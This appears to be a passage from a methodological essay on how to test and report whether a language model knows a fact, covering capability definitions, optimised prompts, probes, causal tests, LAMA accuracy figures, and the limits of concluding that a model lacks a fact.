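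Some philosophers doubt that tacit knowledge is knowledge at all. Knowing the capital of France normally requires some concept of France and of a capital, and a mechanism might produce the right word without either. Budding sets this question aside and uses the term only for its role in explaining behaviour. A researcher who adopts this usage should therefore write "tacit knowledge" rather than "knows".

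### What counts as a capability

In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, Harding and Sharadin (2024) propose that a model can do something if, under some set of conditions, it reliably succeeds whenever it "tries". A model "tries" to add two numbers, in their sense, if adding is the best explanation of its output; they don't mean that it has intentions.

They test this by changing the input in two ways. If a model that answers "57" to "What is 23 + 34?" is adding, its answer should change when 23 becomes 24 and stay the same when "+" becomes "plus". If the prompt begins with "Whatever I ask, output 57", the model will still answer correctly, but it will also say "57" for 24 + 34, so it isn't adding.

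Harding and Sharadin treat the prompt as one of the conditions under which a model performs, like the lighting in a room where an expert examines vases for forgeries. The expert may fail in poor light and still have the expertise. On this view, a model that answers plain questions wrongly may still have the ability being tested, and success with an optimised prompt can show that it does. They recommend comparing models using the best prompt for each, because the same prompt may suit one model and handicap another.

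For birthplaces, this is the earlier test of changing the name. Replacing Dante with John Donne is a poor way to test whether a prompt produces "Florence" for every Italian name, because the answer would change even if it did. Christopher Columbus is a better replacement, because he was Italian but came from Genoa. In general, the ability in question and the suspected shortcut should lead to different answers after the change.

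The rewording test is harder to apply to optimised prompts. Changing one token of a nonsensical prompt doesn't change the question, but it may well change the answer. A strict reading of the test would then imply that the model wasn't trying to name a birthplace. It seems more sensible to keep the optimised prompt fixed and reword only the question. This fits Harding and Sharadin's advice to use only changes that could occur in actual use.

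Their procedure also discards answers that fail the test, which can make a success rate misleading. Suppose a model answers 100 questions, only ten answers pass the test, and nine of those are correct. The success rate is 90% on the ten questions the model counts as having tried, but this is very little evidence about the other 90. Harding and Sharadin warn against broad claims from such a narrow range, so a report should give both the success rate and the share of answers that passed the test.

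The hardest case for Harding and Sharadin's account is a model whose safety training works perfectly, so that no prompt can get it to attempt hate speech. The model might still succeed if it tried, yet most people would say that it had lost the ability. Harding and Sharadin reply that the account can also require some suitable action to be practically available to the model, which for a text model means that outputs of the right kind have enough probability.

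This handles the example, but someone has to decide how much probability is enough. The account therefore needs a stated budget, just as extractable knowledge does.

The budget also depends on what one counts as the model. Harding and Sharadin identify the model with its weights and architecture, but suggest that anything evaluators keep fixed in every test can count as part of it. If a company's chatbot always runs with a system prompt that states Dante's birthplace, one can reasonably say that the chatbot can name the city. A test run with that prompt doesn't justify the same claim about the underlying weights.

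### Decoding, extracting and using

Three separate claims can be made about a model's representation of Dante's birthplace: a probe can decode it, a prompt can extract it, and the model uses it. Budding describes an image classifier that labelled pictures of horses correctly because they all carried the same watermark. A probe might also have been able to detect the shape of a horse in that network's activations. If so, the activations contained information about the shape, but the classifier's answers depended on the watermark.

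Extracting a fact with a prompt doesn't show that the model uses a stored representation of it either, because the prompt may have supplied the answer. A claim about use needs a causal test, such as disturbing the representation and checking whether the answer changes. The claim must also specify the task, because a model might use its link between Dante and Florence when given an optimised prompt but not when asked a plain question.

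Researchers disagree about how far behaviour alone or internal evidence alone can show that a model knows something. *AI Safety Collides with the Overattribution Bias* (Rushing, 2024) discusses a rule that some scientists recommend, under which behaviour is evidence of a cognitive capability only if some theoretical feature of the system justifies the inference. By contrast, *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* questions identifying a model's beliefs from the roles of its internal states and argues for starting with behaviour. It seems safest to require both kinds of evidence before claiming that a model knows a fact in more than a minimal sense.

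| Claim about a model | Evidence it needs | Commonest mistake |
|---|---|---|
| It encodes the fact | A probe or hint-free prompt that succeeds where controls without the fact fail | Crediting the model with what the probe or prompt learned from its own training examples |
| It uses a representation | A change to the representation that alters the answer, while similar changes elsewhere don't | Inferring use from a probe's accuracy |
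| It can be prompted to state the fact | The exact prompt and the success rate over repeated attempts | Assuming that the fact came from the weights |
| It knows the fact | A stated standard of knowledge, correct answers in varied wordings, and controls that rule out guesses and supplied answers | Relying on one correct answer to one optimised prompt |
| It lacks the fact | Failure of several methods that succeed on comparable facts | Treating one failed search as proof |

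### Reporting a result

Jiang and colleagues' experiment with mined and paraphrased prompts could easily lead to the claim "Better prompts show that BERT knows 34.1% of the facts in LAMA." With the controls that Zhong and colleagues later added, a justified version would be:

Prompting the smaller BERT with the best of up to 40 mined or paraphrased templates for each relation raised its accuracy on LAMA's T-REx facts from 31.1% to 34.1%. The best templates were chosen using separate facts. On the facts that a word-counting classifier and two fine-tuned, randomised versions of BERT failed to predict, accuracy rose from 24.3% to 25.6%.

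This sentence names the method, the data, the search budget and the control condition without needing the word "knows". It also shows that the gain was smaller on facts that were harder to guess. A researcher could reasonably add that BERT probably encoded some facts that the hand-written templates had missed, because readers can judge that interpretation against the numbers.

Gao and colleagues similarly recommend a format for knowledge that people want to reuse, which records the conditions under which a statement holds, where it came from and how well people have tested it. For a prompt experiment, the conditions should include the exact model version.

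When a model's answers vary between attempts, an average score can hide how consistently it gets each fact right. Suppose a researcher asks two models for ten facts, four times each. One model gets nine facts right every time, while the other gets the same nine right on some attempts but none of them on all four. Both can state nine of the facts, but only the first does so reliably. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) separates these cases by reporting a ceiling, the share of tasks that a model completes at least once, and a floor, the share that it completes every time. In this example, both models have a ceiling of 90%, but the floor is 90% for the first and 0% for the second.

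### Why absence is relative to the methods tried

A single hint-free prompt can show that a model encodes a fact, but no number of failed prompts can rule out that another would work. Even for one prompt, repeated failure only limits how high the success rate can be, as with the answers that never appeared in Gekhman and colleagues' 1,000 samples. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) puts the 95% upper limit after K failures at about

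$$\frac{3}{K}$$

With 128 failures, the limit is about 2.3%. The paper treats success rates below that as effectively zero. This is sensible for many purposes, but a model with a 2% success rate would still answer correctly about 20 times in 1,000 attempts.

The rule helps much less with a search over prompts. Suppose 200 five-token prompts, drawn at random, all fail. Then probably no more than about 1.5% of all such prompts work, but with BERT's vocabulary that could still be $3\times10^{20}$ prompts. An optimiser also doesn't draw its candidates at random, so the rule doesn't strictly apply to its failures.

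Other methods may succeed where prompts fail. Hongler and colleagues suggest comparing how probable a statement s is after two different introductions:

$$\Delta(s)=\log P(s\mid\text{"The following statement is true:"})-\log P(s\mid\text{"The following statement is false:"})$$

A positive value suggests that the model treats the statement as true, even if it would never generate that statement. For Dante, one would compare the value for Florence with the values for other cities, averaging over several wordings. This could reveal a fact that sampling missed, although Florence might also get a higher value because the city is famous.

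Fine-tuning can draw out more knowledge than prompting, but it changes the weights. Harding and Sharadin therefore treat a success as indirect evidence about the original model, and only if the fine-tuning took very little computation. Failures are ambiguous too. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* lists some ordinary reasons for failure, such as too few examples or training that never settles on a solution. A model might also do a task better in its own way than by imitating humans, so training it on human demonstrations would understate its ability.

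A justified claim that a model lacks a fact might read: "Five prompt searches, each with 1,000 candidates, all failed to produce the fact, as did fine-tuning on 500 related examples. The same methods recovered 90 of 100 facts that we had planted in the model." The recovery rate shows how often the methods miss a fact that the model has, at least for planted facts.

Training data is sometimes better evidence that a model lacks a fact than any failed prompt search could be. For example, TOFU's authors are invented, so a model that wasn't trained on the dataset has had no chance to learn the facts it made up about them.
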